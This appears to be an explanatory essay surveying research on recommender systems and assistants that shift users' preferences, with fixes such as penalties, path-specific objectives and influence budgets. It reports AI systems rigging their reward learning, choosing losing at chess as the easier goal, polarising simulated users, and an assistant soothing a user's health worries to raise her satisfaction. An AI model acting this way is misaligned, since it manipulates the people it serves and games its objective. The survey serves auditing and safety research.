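The system in Bob's example already knows what each Bob wants. Real systems have to learn this, usually while acting on what they have learned so far, and they may be able to influence what they learn. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) devised a test for this in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Their running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal and earns a reward of 10, while medicine earns 1.

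In their terms, a learning process is a rule that turns a history of actions and observations into probabilities for each candidate reward function R. The process is uninfluenceable if those probabilities depend only on what the history reveals about the environment μ, meaning the facts the learner starts with and can't alter:

P(R | history) = sum over every possible μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

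The learner can discover which environment it is in, but it can't change which reward function goes with that environment. A process is riggable if the learner's choice of policy can change the average reward function it expects to end up with, and unriggable otherwise.

The child's situation depends on the parents:

- If they always agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.
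- If each parent's answer is a separate coin toss, the child expects an even mix of the two careers whichever parent she asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, her choice of parent decides her career.
- If her mother is certain to say "banker" and her father "doctor", the process is riggable, and she chooses her career by choosing whom to ask.

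Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse is not always true, as the coin tosses show, but Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial version of it. If the set of possible environments is rich enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward functions, and therefore the same best behaviour.

Riggable processes can produce perverse behaviour. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and the system loses 1 point for asking the mother, whatever the career.

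| Parent asked | Score by the banker's reward function | Score by the doctor's reward function | Score the learner counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | 9, as a banker |
| Father | 10 | 1 | 1, as a doctor |

Asking the father is better under either reward function, but the learner asks the mother because her answer gives it the reward function that is easier to satisfy. The researchers prove that a process is riggable exactly when its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best-scoring policy makes a choice certain to be worse under every candidate reward function. Unriggable processes never lead to such a choice, but they aren't safe either. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program can arrange beforehand to earn its reward when the other side wins. Each reward function remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but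 the program will make the switch because losing at chess is easier than winning.

In a small simulation, a learner in the role of a child would have heard "doctor" from either parent, so it avoided asking them. It stayed undecided, went for the banker's money and scored 4.9 points by its own measure, but −0.1 by the doctor's reward function. A company that skips a survey because it expects bad news does much the same. A feed is in the child's position whenever its choice of videos affects which tastes it records.

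As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. If people tell a system to maximise whatever reward function someone puts in an envelope an hour from now, the system can write one itself. It gains nothing by doing this if its goal is to maximise what the person would have written had nobody switched it on. However, people must then settle a great deal in advance, because a process they can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for recommenders, where letting users correct their feeds is one of the more attractive safeguards. It would be better to keep these controls and check whether the system can steer how people use them than to remove them just to pass the test.

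### Incentives that a change in training can expose

An incentive can exist without affecting what a system does. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. They call it revealed if the learning algorithm, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. Training on one recommendation at a time may hide the incentive to change users, because the algorithm never links a recommendation to its later effect on the score. An engineer who then switches training methods for unrelated reasons may reveal the incentive.

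The researchers built small "unit tests" to catch this. In one, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more now but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. The learner is set to maximize reward on the current step only, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now for more reward later, as a recommender would if it accepted fewer clicks now to make a user easier to please.

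Learners given ordinary training almost always passed the test. They often failed when population-based training was added, which runs many copies of a learner, scores them at intervals and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This selection favoured copies that had given up immediate reward for more reward later, even though each copy ignored future reward while learning.

Q-learning, a simpler algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, could fail too. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time despite its one-step setting. Because it usually repeated its last move, most of its experience was of cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, or defecting after defecting, which loses half a point. Its estimate for cooperation was therefore about as high as its estimate for defection. This is the most useful result for an auditor,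 because it shows that a horizon of 1 in the code doesn't guarantee one-step behaviour.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users a topic increases their interest in it, and users who dislike what they see visit less often, so the system can improve its accuracy in undesirable ways, by making its users more predictable or driving away the unpredictable ones. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also shifted faster. At the same accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only once accuracy passed 60%, so a weak prototype may look harmless when a stronger version would not. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, and they found that the training method made it worse.

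The proposed fix, context swapping, moves each learner between copies of the environment, so that if it gives up reward now for more later, another learner gets the later reward. This largely worked in the unit tests but not in the news simulation, which is a good reason to test safeguards in a setting that resembles the real product.

### A simulated feed that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that does plan ahead. It makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing items and a 10% chance for each of the others. Seeing an item from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on their own side's items, up to a limit of 75%. This rule greatly simplifies a finding from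 research on real social media users that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

The researchers trained the system by Q-learning on five types of user, then ran the trained system 10,000 times on each type. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which way they leaned. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing items, which these users seldom clicked. In the second half it recommended left-wing items, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it gave centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with types of user that were not in the training set.

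Simple Q-learning provably converges on the best-scoring policy in a problem like this, so the tampering came from the objective rather than a training accident. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm will find and use a polarising effect if one exists. It can't show that real users respond this way, because the researchers built the effect in.

A cruder recommender, which picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful one, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that training can produce tampering even when decent alternatives exist. But the cruder system also polarises people, since about three of its ten random picks come from the opposing side. A recommender that never polarised anyone might earn noticeably less, but the comparison doesn't test this.

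The definition of tampering suggests a practical test. An auditor trains the system in a simulator, then trains it again in a copy where recommendations don't affect users' later preferences. If the two policies make different recommendations in the same situation, the first system is exploiting its power over users. Training several systems of each kind would help, since two runs can differ by chance. This test misses side effects, because a system can behave identically in both simulators and still change people in the first. Comparing users with how they would have been had the system done nothing catches those cases.

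### Do real recommenders plan far enough for this to matter?

Much of this evidence comes from systems that plan many steps ahead, which most commercial recommenders may not do. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes reinforcement-learning recommenders as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed, but Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that major platforms such as Facebook had already begun to integrate them. Outsiders can't easily tell how widely they are used.

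A system can gain from influencing its users without planning ahead, as clickbait shows. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about chatbots that tailor a single reply to win approval. Repeated retraining can also give a one-step system a long horizon. Suppose a recommender predicts, for each video, how long the whole session will last if it shows that video next, and then picks the video with the longest prediction. (YouTube was optimising session watch time in 2016.) Engineers retrain the predictor on the resulting sessions, whose length depends partly on the system's own later picks. Each round of retraining therefore accounts for the better later picks produced by the previous round, and improves on them again. If the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the policy that a long-horizon planner would have chosen. Nobody knows how close real systems come, because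 predictions are noisy, users and content keep changing, and filters change the recommendations after the system makes them.

Human decisions may also lengthen the horizon. When a company tests many versions of its ranking system and keeps those with the best monthly retention, it selects between systems much as population-based training does, even if each version optimizes only for the next click.

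A system can also change people without gaining anything. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a mathematical model of a bandit algorithm, which learns from the feedback on each recommendation and assumes the user's tastes are fixed. In the model, tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm recommends, so the algorithm keeps shifting the preferences it is estimating. Versions that more often repeat the recommendations that already seem to work can polarise users.

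The objection is therefore right that a feed with little ability to plan is unlikely to carry out a deliberate campaign like the one in the political simulation. The test is still worth running, because simpler kinds of influence don't require a campaign.

### Questions for an auditor

1. Who supplies the reward, and when? If it comes from users after the system has had time to change them, the objective probably resembles real-time reward.
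2. What is the longest period that any training metric covers? Under repeated retraining, a system that predicts monthly retention may have a horizon of a month, whatever its settings say.
3. Does anything outside the main training loop, such as automatic tuning or experiments on live users, select versions by their longer-term results?
4. In a simulator where users can change, what does the best-scoring policy do to them compared with inaction? The auditor should try many horizons and ask who decided what "inaction" means.
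5. Does the policy change when recommendations no longer affect later preferences?
6. Can the system's own actions shift what it expects to learn about users, or let it avoid asking?
7. How much reward would the system lose if it left users' preferences alone? If the answer is "very little", the company has a cheap way to remove the incentive and should have to explain why it hasn't.

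## Judging the system by preferences it did not shape

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues use this example to ask whether the assistant should obey the earlier or the later Alice. The question is harder if the assistant helped change her mind. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied, though the earlier Alice would have been horrified.

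The influence test can't show whether such a change is for the worse. Judging that requires a baseline of preferences that the system did not shape. There are several candidates, and each gives bad results for somebody, so choosing one is a design decision that a team should make openly and be ready to defend.

### Six ways to decide whose scores count

The score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to step t is r_t(θ). The person starts in state θ₀ and is in state θ_H after H steps. Real-time reward adds up r_t(θ_t), the scores the person would give each step in their state at that step. The alternatives use scores from other cognitive states.

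Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, but does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to start, but he would hate being a poet.

The table shows what each objective maximises on average and what its best-scoring policy does with Bob in his usual state, Diana when she is tired on her couch, and Derek.

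| Objective | What the system maximises | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Σ r_t(θ₀) | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Final | Σ r_t(θ_H) | Shows conspiracy videos | Nudges her to exercise | Pushes him until the last step |
| Natural-shift | Σ P_noop(θ_t = θ) × r_t(θ), over all t and θ | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Pushes him into poetry |
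| Constrained | Σ r_t(θ_t), without changing how θ evolves | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged | Σ r_t(θ*), for one state θ* that the designer picks | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single sum; every θ must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves him alone |

### The reluctant poet

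The initial objective scores the system only by the preferences a person started with, but it can still lead the system to change those preferences. Suppose that at the start Derek would score every step of life as a poet at 10 (an invented number). The assistant maximises that score by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there. Once he is a poet, he scores each step at −10. After ten such steps, the total is 100 by his initial preferences and −100 by his new ones. The assistant gained nothing from the change in his preferences, which happened because living as a poet changed what he wanted.

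Carroll and colleagues point out that the gap between the two totals can be arbitrarily large. In their other example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so a health assistant has to make him aim for three to get him to two. It does this by making him anxious about dehydration. Charlie now drinks the amount he originally wanted to. His earlier self would have scored this at 0, meaning no disappointment, but the anxious Charlie scores it at −5.

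### Lock-in

The initial objective can also have the opposite fault, lock-in, which means holding a person to earlier preferences that they have changed or would have changed. The term comes from debates about whether advanced AI could fix the values of a whole society, but lock-in can also happen to a single user. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when the developers record his preferences, the best-scoring policy keeps showing him the videos. If he happens to return to his usual self, the policy converts him again over his objections. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned its goals from a new client could keep encouraging the unhealthy thought patterns the client arrived with.

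Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a person and a robot share a kitchen, and the person comes to enjoy whichever task they do. Someone who at first cares only about serving finished dishes might drop an onion into a pot because it is on the way, and find that they like doing it. A robot that maximises the person's initial preferences would score better by blocking them from reaching the onions.

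Recording preferences again every few months may not help, because someone who is already locked in will say they want to stay as they are. Established platforms have this problem from the start, because the "initial" preferences of a user who joined ten years ago are only the earliest ones the team can recover, and older versions of the ranking may have helped form them.

### Hindsight, natural change and ideal selves

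The final objective relies on hindsight, since people are often better judges of an experience once they know how it turned out. But it gives the system more freedom to manipulate than any of the others, because no earlier opinion counts. Under real-time reward, converting Bob is worthwhile only from the third step. Under the final objective it is worthwhile in one step, because Bob does the scoring after he has become a believer. He gives the video 100, whereas his usual self would have given inaction 10. For Derek, the best-scoring policy keeps him writing until the last step and then stops, so that he regains his old ambition in time to approve of all the poetry. Developers come close to this objective when they train chatbots on ratings that people give after reading an answer.

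People also change on their own, and the natural-shift objective accounts for this. It weights the scores by how likely each cognitive state would be at each step if the system did nothing. This avoids some lock-in, because if Alice would have changed her mind about food anyway, her later opinion counts.

However, the scores then come from a hypothetical person who never experiences what the system does. In the earlier clickbait example, if inaction means showing ordinary news, the hypothetical reader never becomes disillusioned, so over five steps the objective gives clickbait 5 × 3 = 15 points and news 5 × 2 = 10. The real reader would give the clickbait 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7. The objective also does not reward improving people's preferences beyond how they would have developed on their own, although such improvement is much of the point of a tutor or a therapist.

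The constrained objective maximises real-time reward only among policies that meet the condition for no influence, P(ξ | π) = P(ξ | π_noop). This protects Bob and Derek. But almost every useful action influences someone, and in most of the examples only doing nothing meets the condition.

A designer who is sure which cognitive state should count can privilege it. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed ideal versions of a person, such as one who knows more and thinks faster, though nobody can put a real user into that state and ask what they prefer. The natural choice for Bob is his usual self, and for Diana it is perhaps her energised one. No general formula can make both choices, because the two cases have the same numbers. Privileging a state also doesn't ensure that the person stays in it, since a designer who picked the ambitious Derek would again make him a miserable poet.

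### Acting only when every version of the person agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a cautious alternative. Write EU_θ(π) for the total score that someone in state θ would expect to give the system's whole run under policy π. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every cognitive state θ the person could reach.

Doing nothing always passes this test, so a second condition, Pareto efficiency, rules it out when a better policy also passes. The system must pick a passing policy that no other passing policy improves on for one state while being at least as good for all the rest.

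Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. A Taylor who had become a cook would prefer that the system encourage cooking, and one who had become a teacher would prefer that it encourage teaching, but every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome. Encouraging either career therefore passes. The method avoids a weakness of real-time reward because it doesn't depend on whether a point from the cook is worth as much as a point from the teacher. But it also lets the system choose Taylor's career arbitrarily, since both options are efficient. Carroll and colleagues suggest using voting rules to choose between such policies and leave the details to later work.

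Bob gets no such help, because his usual self would score inaction at 30 points over three steps, and each video in place of inaction lowers that score by 110. No policy that includes a video can pass. For the same reason, no policy that gets Diana off the couch can pass. The test also lets the preferences in any state that the system could bring about rule out a policy. If an assistant could turn someone into a person who resents all assistance, that possible person's preferences could block every helpful action.

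Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that in practice the rule would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, but reply that if a system has no unambiguously good action available, it may be that nobody should build it. This reply is reasonable for a companion chatbot with a strong influence over lonely users, but less convincing for Diana's fitness app, which someone might install because they know they will not feel like exercising.

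The right baseline depends on why people use the product. People come to a tutor or a therapist partly to change, so holding them to their initial preferences defeats the purpose. Most people who open a news feed have not asked it to change them, so cautious objectives sacrifice less there. A team can also score a planned system under several baselines. If the scores agree, the choice of baseline matters little, and where they disagree, people should look at the individual cases.

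### Penalising a recommender for the tastes it creates

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built two baselines into a training procedure. They name a few "safe shifts", changes in taste they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from these as suspect, so they don't have to define which changes are bad. One safe shift is no change at all, which makes the user's initial preferences the baseline. The other is the change that random recommendations would produce. This stands in for an unobservable ideal, the way someone's tastes would develop if they could see and consider everything on offer.

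The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect logs of the lists that past users saw and the items they chose.
2. Train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from their history. No log contains the preferences themselves, so the researchers assume a choice model, a rule that turns preferences into the probability of choosing each item on a list. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices in the logs.
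3. Simulate a new policy. The policy produces a list, the network and choice model predict what the user picks, and both the list and the pick join the history for the next round. Many such runs forecast how tastes would move under a policy that no real user has met.
4. Run the same simulation with random recommendations.
5. Score the items that users pick under the new policy three times: by the preferences they would have by then, by their initial preferences, and by those they would have formed with random recommendations.
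6. Train the policy again, with a penalty for the gaps between the first score and the other two.

Both preferences and items are lists of numbers. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up gives the value of an item to a user. If u_t is the user's preferences under the new policy, v_t their preferences under a safe shift, and x_t the item they pick, then

gap = expected sum of (u_t · x_t − v_t · x_t) over all steps.

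Suppose a user's preferences move from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0), where the first number stands for gossip and the second for science, and the system shows them pure gossip, (1, 0). The item scores 1 under their new preferences and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 under their initial ones. The difference of 0.4 comes from the change in the user's preferences.

The gap can also be negative. If the same user picks pure science, (0, 1), it scores 0 under their new preferences and 0.8 under their initial ones, so the gap is −0.8. The gaps for the two items add up to −0.4, although the user's tastes have changed a lot. The measure therefore penalises only changes that make the system's own picks look better than they otherwise would.

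Subtracting a penalty is equivalent to adding the other scores. For example, engagement minus a third of each gap equals the average of the three scores. The experiments used this equal weighting.

### What the penalty cost

The researchers tested the procedure on simulated users, because checking it requires knowing people's true preferences. The logs held 10,000 histories of ten steps each. The simulated users tended to adopt tastes that suited what they expected to see, and users with certain tastes chose more predictably. A system could therefore raise engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The table gives average totals over ten steps for systems that trained directly on these users. Short-sighted systems maximise only the next step, while far-sighted systems plan ahead.

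| Items scored by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Far-sighted, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Far-sighted, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted system got the most engagement, but its picks scored −0.08 when judged by users' original preferences. The penalty cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and raised that score to 6.21. A company could use these figures to estimate how much engagement it would lose by adding the penalty.

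The winning total of 16.05 shows that the training worked, but not that users were better off, because it is the sum of the three scores that the penalised systems were trained to maximise. The penalised far-sighted system's picks suited people's initial preferences (6.21) better than the preferences they held at the time of the picks (5.28), which suggests a little lock-in.

A real platform would have to train on its model of the users instead of on the users themselves. When the researchers did this, the penalised system did almost as well, with a true total of 15.52. But the model overestimated the total for the system without a penalty, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The penalised system still ranked higher, so a team could use such a model to compare policies, but a team that approved any policy above a fixed score could easily approve a bad one.

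Moving from simulated users to real ones would be a large step. The method assumed a known rule for how users choose. When the researchers tried a somewhat mistaken rule, the estimates stayed fairly accurate. A platform could also detect a mistaken rule in its own data, because the rule would predict choices less accurately. But real tastes also depend on beliefs about the world, which would take far more data to learn. The researchers also designed the setting to reward manipulation, and other settings may not.

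On a real platform, random recommendations can only draw on what the platform already holds. If creators have spent years making lurid videos because the old ranking rewarded them, a random selection will be lurid too, and tastes formed by watching it would still be influenced by the system. A curated or chronological selection might be a better baseline, though each would need to be justified.

### Removing the motive instead of penalising the result

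A system penalized for changing people still has something to gain from changing them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove that gain. They build on the concept of an instrumental control incentive, from *Agent Incentives* by Everitt, Carey and colleagues. A system can have such an incentive over a user's tastes, for example, only if its action affects those tastes and the tastes in turn affect its reward. Cutting this causal path removes the incentive.

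Farquhar and colleagues first separate out the "delicate" part of the world, meaning anything that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political beliefs are their example. They then choose a default action and forecast what the delicate part, Z, would do if the system took it. Each candidate action a gets the reward it would earn if everything else responded to a while Z followed the forecast:

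score of a = expected reward under a, with Z as it would be under the default action.

The system cannot change this score by influencing Z. A designer can make the forecast by simulating a trustworthy policy, writing down a rule for how Z usually changes, or assuming that Z stays the same. Simulating a trustworthy policy is the most principled method, but it requires the best simulator.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but someone is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and gets 10. The path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river anyway, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar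 and colleagues often want this flexibility, since the agent can respond to changes it had no incentive to cause.

The same flexibility is more of a concern in a feed. A system that recalculates its forecast from the user's present tastes treats any change it has accidentally caused as the new starting point. If careless recommendations turned Bob into a believer, the system would have no incentive to convert him further, but it would choose later recommendations to suit his new tastes.

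The method also depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that accidental effects on the delicate part are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but not under random fumbling. To see what happens without stability, they used the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built, in which users come to like whatever they see. They treated users' tastes as delicate but allowed the system to influence users' loyalty. All three kinds of forecast slowed the drift in tastes, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But tastes still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random. An accurate system shows people the same topics more often, so in that simulation it changes their tastes faster as a side effect.

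The method fails in the same way for Derek. If the assistant scores its actions as though he would always love poetry, it pushes him into poetry and his preferences change as a side effect. No test can prove that people's preferences are stable, although an example can prove that they aren't. Beyond a single step, even a perfect experiment can't measure the path-specific score without further assumptions, so this method needs a simulator as much as the penalty does. It suits settings where the main worry is deliberate steering. A team has to limit the preference change itself if ordinary accurate service is enough to cause it.

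### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran propose such a limit. Their starting point is that influence is unavoidable and often welcome, so a rule should govern how much of it there is. Let Δ(t) be the distance between a person's expected preferences at time t under the system and under a reference policy. A system is acceptable only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step.

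B is the influence budget for the whole period. This budget relaxes the constrained objective, which in effect permits no difference. The reference policy for an educational system could be a human tutor rather than inaction, so that the system has to account only for how its effects on pupils differ from a good teacher's.

In an invented example, a listener's taste for jazz would stay at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the reference policy, but a music app raises it by 0.05 a week for four weeks and then leaves it at 0.4. Over ten weeks the distances are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and then 0.20 seven times, which add up to 1.7. Of that total, 1.2 comes from the last six weeks, when the app changed nothing further, because a lasting change counts again every week. Counting it repeatedly is sensible if the concern is lasting influence, but the budget B then has to grow with the length of the period.

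Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the reference at any time. With δ_max at 0.1, the app would break the rule in the third week, even though it never moved the listener more than 0.05 in a week. Limiting speed would require comparing each week's distance with the previous week's.

Comparing expected preferences can also miss large shifts. If a feed is equally likely to push a moderate user to the far left or the far right, the user's average position may not move, so the distance between averages would be zero. An auditor should compare the whole spread of outcomes, as the constrained objective does.

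The proposal leaves each team to choose B, δ_max, the distance measure and the reference policy. Kanwal and Tran warn against always using inaction as the reference, because the path that someone is already on may include addiction, discrimination or violence. A system that stayed close to that path would pass the test while leaving the person in that situation. They also suggest other limits, such as requiring that the system not worsen a user's factual errors and that the user endorse the result at the end. The second limit has the same weakness as the final objective, because a manipulated user may also endorse the result.

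### Whether the person wanted to change

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives the example of one author, who dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them because he feels he is missing out. If a recipe app gave him a taste for mushrooms, a penalty for shifting preferences would apply just as it would if the app had given him a taste for gambling. Ashton and Franklin argue that causal methods can at best show that the app caused the change, and that only his meta-preferences can show whether it was welcome.

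They separate several kinds of meta-preference. Someone with a guilty pleasure can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, without wanting to lose the enjoyment in future. People also care how their preferences change, and most would accept changes that come from learning but reject those that come from manipulation. Knowing people's meta-preferences could distinguish Bob from Diana. Diana might say on a calm Sunday that she wants her app to nudge her when she is tired, while Bob might say that he never wants anyone to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues agree that letting people score the change from one set of preferences to another would capture such views better than their own model does.

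Defenders of baselines can reply that their methods are for cases where nobody knows what the user would welcome. In the 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues said that their list of safe shifts was incomplete and that the penalty would also penalize some harmless changes. This is a good answer for an auditor, who can treat a large gap as only a reason to investigate. It is a weaker answer for automatic training, where the penalty suppresses the taste for mushrooms before anyone has looked into it.

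Another reply is to use path-specific objectives, which allow welcome changes as side effects without requiring anyone to rank one set of tastes above another. But such a system can't be designed to help someone who has asked to change. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice. It is hard to see how a team could make that choice well without knowing which changes its users would resent.

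Ashton and Franklin propose asking users for consent. A system that could predict how a recommendation would change someone could warn them first, much as film ratings warn of upsetting content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. Someone who learns that the system has classified them as a fan of 1970s musicals could explain that they only watched them on one unusual weekend. As with Brown's smoker, observing behaviour is not enough to learn what someone values. Interviews about past choices are one way to ask them.

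Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that a system could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with the user's approval. A converted Bob may well be glad that he has seen the truth. Meta-preferences therefore need their own baseline, and the best argument for using them is that they tend to change more slowly than preferences. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too. A team could ask users about their meta-preferences before they have had much exposure to the system, record the answers, and ask again after major life events.

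Even then, Alice's case is hard because she has withdrawn her meta-preference, the instruction to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. If her doctor has given her good news in the meantime, the assistant should probably order the food. But if the assistant has spent those months telling her not to worry, her new instruction deserves less weight. Checking this would require a record of what the assistant told her.

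## Asking what people attended to in past choices

Before deciding whether to order the fast food, Alice's assistant could ask what she looks for when she chooses a meal, and which meals she turned down last week because they lacked it. Edelman proposes learning people's values from their answers to questions like these instead of from their choices alone.

Revealed preference takes the options as given and records which one a person chooses, but people often have certain options only because they were looking for them. Edelman gives the example of making a witty remark to colleagues, choosing it over a weaker one or over silence. Both remarks occurred to him because he had already decided to direct his attention to finding witty things to say. A colleague who was listening for mistakes would have had different remarks to choose from. Edelman calls a settled habit of attention like this an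 attentional policy, and thinks that adopting it reveals more about him than his choice of remark.

Attentional policies reflect real trade-offs, which is also one of the main advantages of revealed preference. Edelman would like to be kind, precise, humble and inspiring at once, but looking for jokes uses up the attention he would need. The policies are also more specific than a word like "honesty", which for one person means noticing how they feel about each topic and letting it show, and for another means spotting where a listener might get a false impression and correcting it.

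### Policies people hold for their own sake

Some attentional policies are only means to an end. A driver watches the road to avoid a crash, and an employee speaks carefully because the boss fires anyone who is imprecise. Edelman calls the reasoning behind such policies instrumental, because it weighs expected benefits against drawbacks. His contrasting example is someone who tells a friend about a struggle, finds that the friendship grows stronger, and decides to be more honest with friends in future. This person has concluded that honesty is part of what makes a friendship good. The benefits support that conclusion, but the person would stay honest even if the benefits stopped. Edelman calls this kind of policy a constitutive attentional policy, and argues that such policies deserve to be called a person's values.

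This definition leaves out some things people ordinarily call values, such as political causes and views about how a family or nation should be. But it separates what scientists do out of a passion for truth from what they do to get tenure. You can't tell these apart from a publication record, because both motives produce papers.

### The interview, step by step

Edelman sketches an interview for finding these policies and checking that they are real. For example, it could check someone's claim that they look for chances to be vulnerable with friends.

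1. **Setting.** The person names a common situation, such as socialising or a difficult conversation, and says what they attend to most in it.
2. **Recent occasions.** The interviewer asks about recent moments of that kind and what options the person noticed. Someone who really looks for chances to be vulnerable should remember several, including some they didn't take.
3. **Limits.** The interviewer asks when the policy applies. Edelman doesn't try to be vulnerable when giving directions to a stranger, or with his father, and people who use a policy usually know such exceptions.
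4. **Reasons.** The interviewer asks why the policy is wise in that situation. One or two reasons that point to a single result, such as keeping a job, suggest an instrumental policy. Diffuse reasons, with a sense that there are more to discover, suggest a constitutive one.
5. **Removing the reasons.** The interviewer asks the person to imagine getting the same benefits without the policy, or having a clone carry it out. The careful employee would be glad to leave the careful speaking to a clone. Someone who values honesty with friends would want to do the confiding themselves.
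6. **Attention.** The interviewer asks whether the person monitors the results while acting. The employee keeps checking that the job is safe, whereas the friend's attention is on the conversation.

Edelman reports that the signs in steps 4 to 6 almost always coincide, but he gives no figures, and his draft has only a placeholder where a sample interview should be. The clone question can also mislead, so an interviewer should not rely on it alone. An exhausted parent, for example, might happily send a clone to a crying baby and still regard caring for the child as part of a good life.

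### Janet's job

Edelman applies the method to Janet, who takes a job at a company he calls Soulcrushingjobs.com. She says the job is the only way her children can eat, that she would feel crushing guilt if she refused it, and that she believes in taking responsibility for her family. Under revealed preference, her choice would show that she prefers this job to her alternatives.

The interviewer first checks whether taking responsibility is a constitutive policy for Janet, then asks how she came to consider this job. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, she should have found a variety of options, perhaps including retraining or moving closer to relatives, whereas a search for any job that would feed her family should have produced a narrower list. Edelman calls a choice meaningful when constitutive policies mainly drove it. If they didn't, Janet would really prefer a better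 situation, in which she could choose by her values.

Edelman proposes that recommenders and welfare calculations count only meaningful choices as preferences. Suppose 1,000 people in a town without buses buy cars, and interviews find that 900 of them were only looking for a way to get to work. Revealed preference would count all 1,000 purchases in favour of cars, while Edelman's version would count 100. The interviewer can then ask those 900 whether they wish they had had different options, which could reveal demand for a bus. Companies would also gain less by narrowing people's options, because the resulting sales would no longer count as evidence of satisfaction. Edelman isn't sure how to include the answers about missing options in welfare calculations.

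Janet's case also shows a weakness in the test, since a short list of options may mean that she was desperate or only that her town has one employer. So the interviewer should ask what she looked for and failed to find. Even if she looked for any paid work only as a means to an end, she presumably cares about her children for their own sake, and ignoring her choice would discard evidence of how much she will sacrifice for them. It would be better to record that she accepted a bad job for her children's sake, but not that she likes the job. Discounting forced choices altogether would also give less weight to poor people, who have to make more such choices.

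### Why a history is harder to implant than a slogan

To pass Edelman's interview, someone who picked up a slogan from a speech would need to describe occasions when they acted on it, chances they passed up, and situations where it doesn't apply. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that people learn these details only by regularly making such choices. Rousing speeches and social pressure should therefore affect what people say they value more than what they can describe having done.

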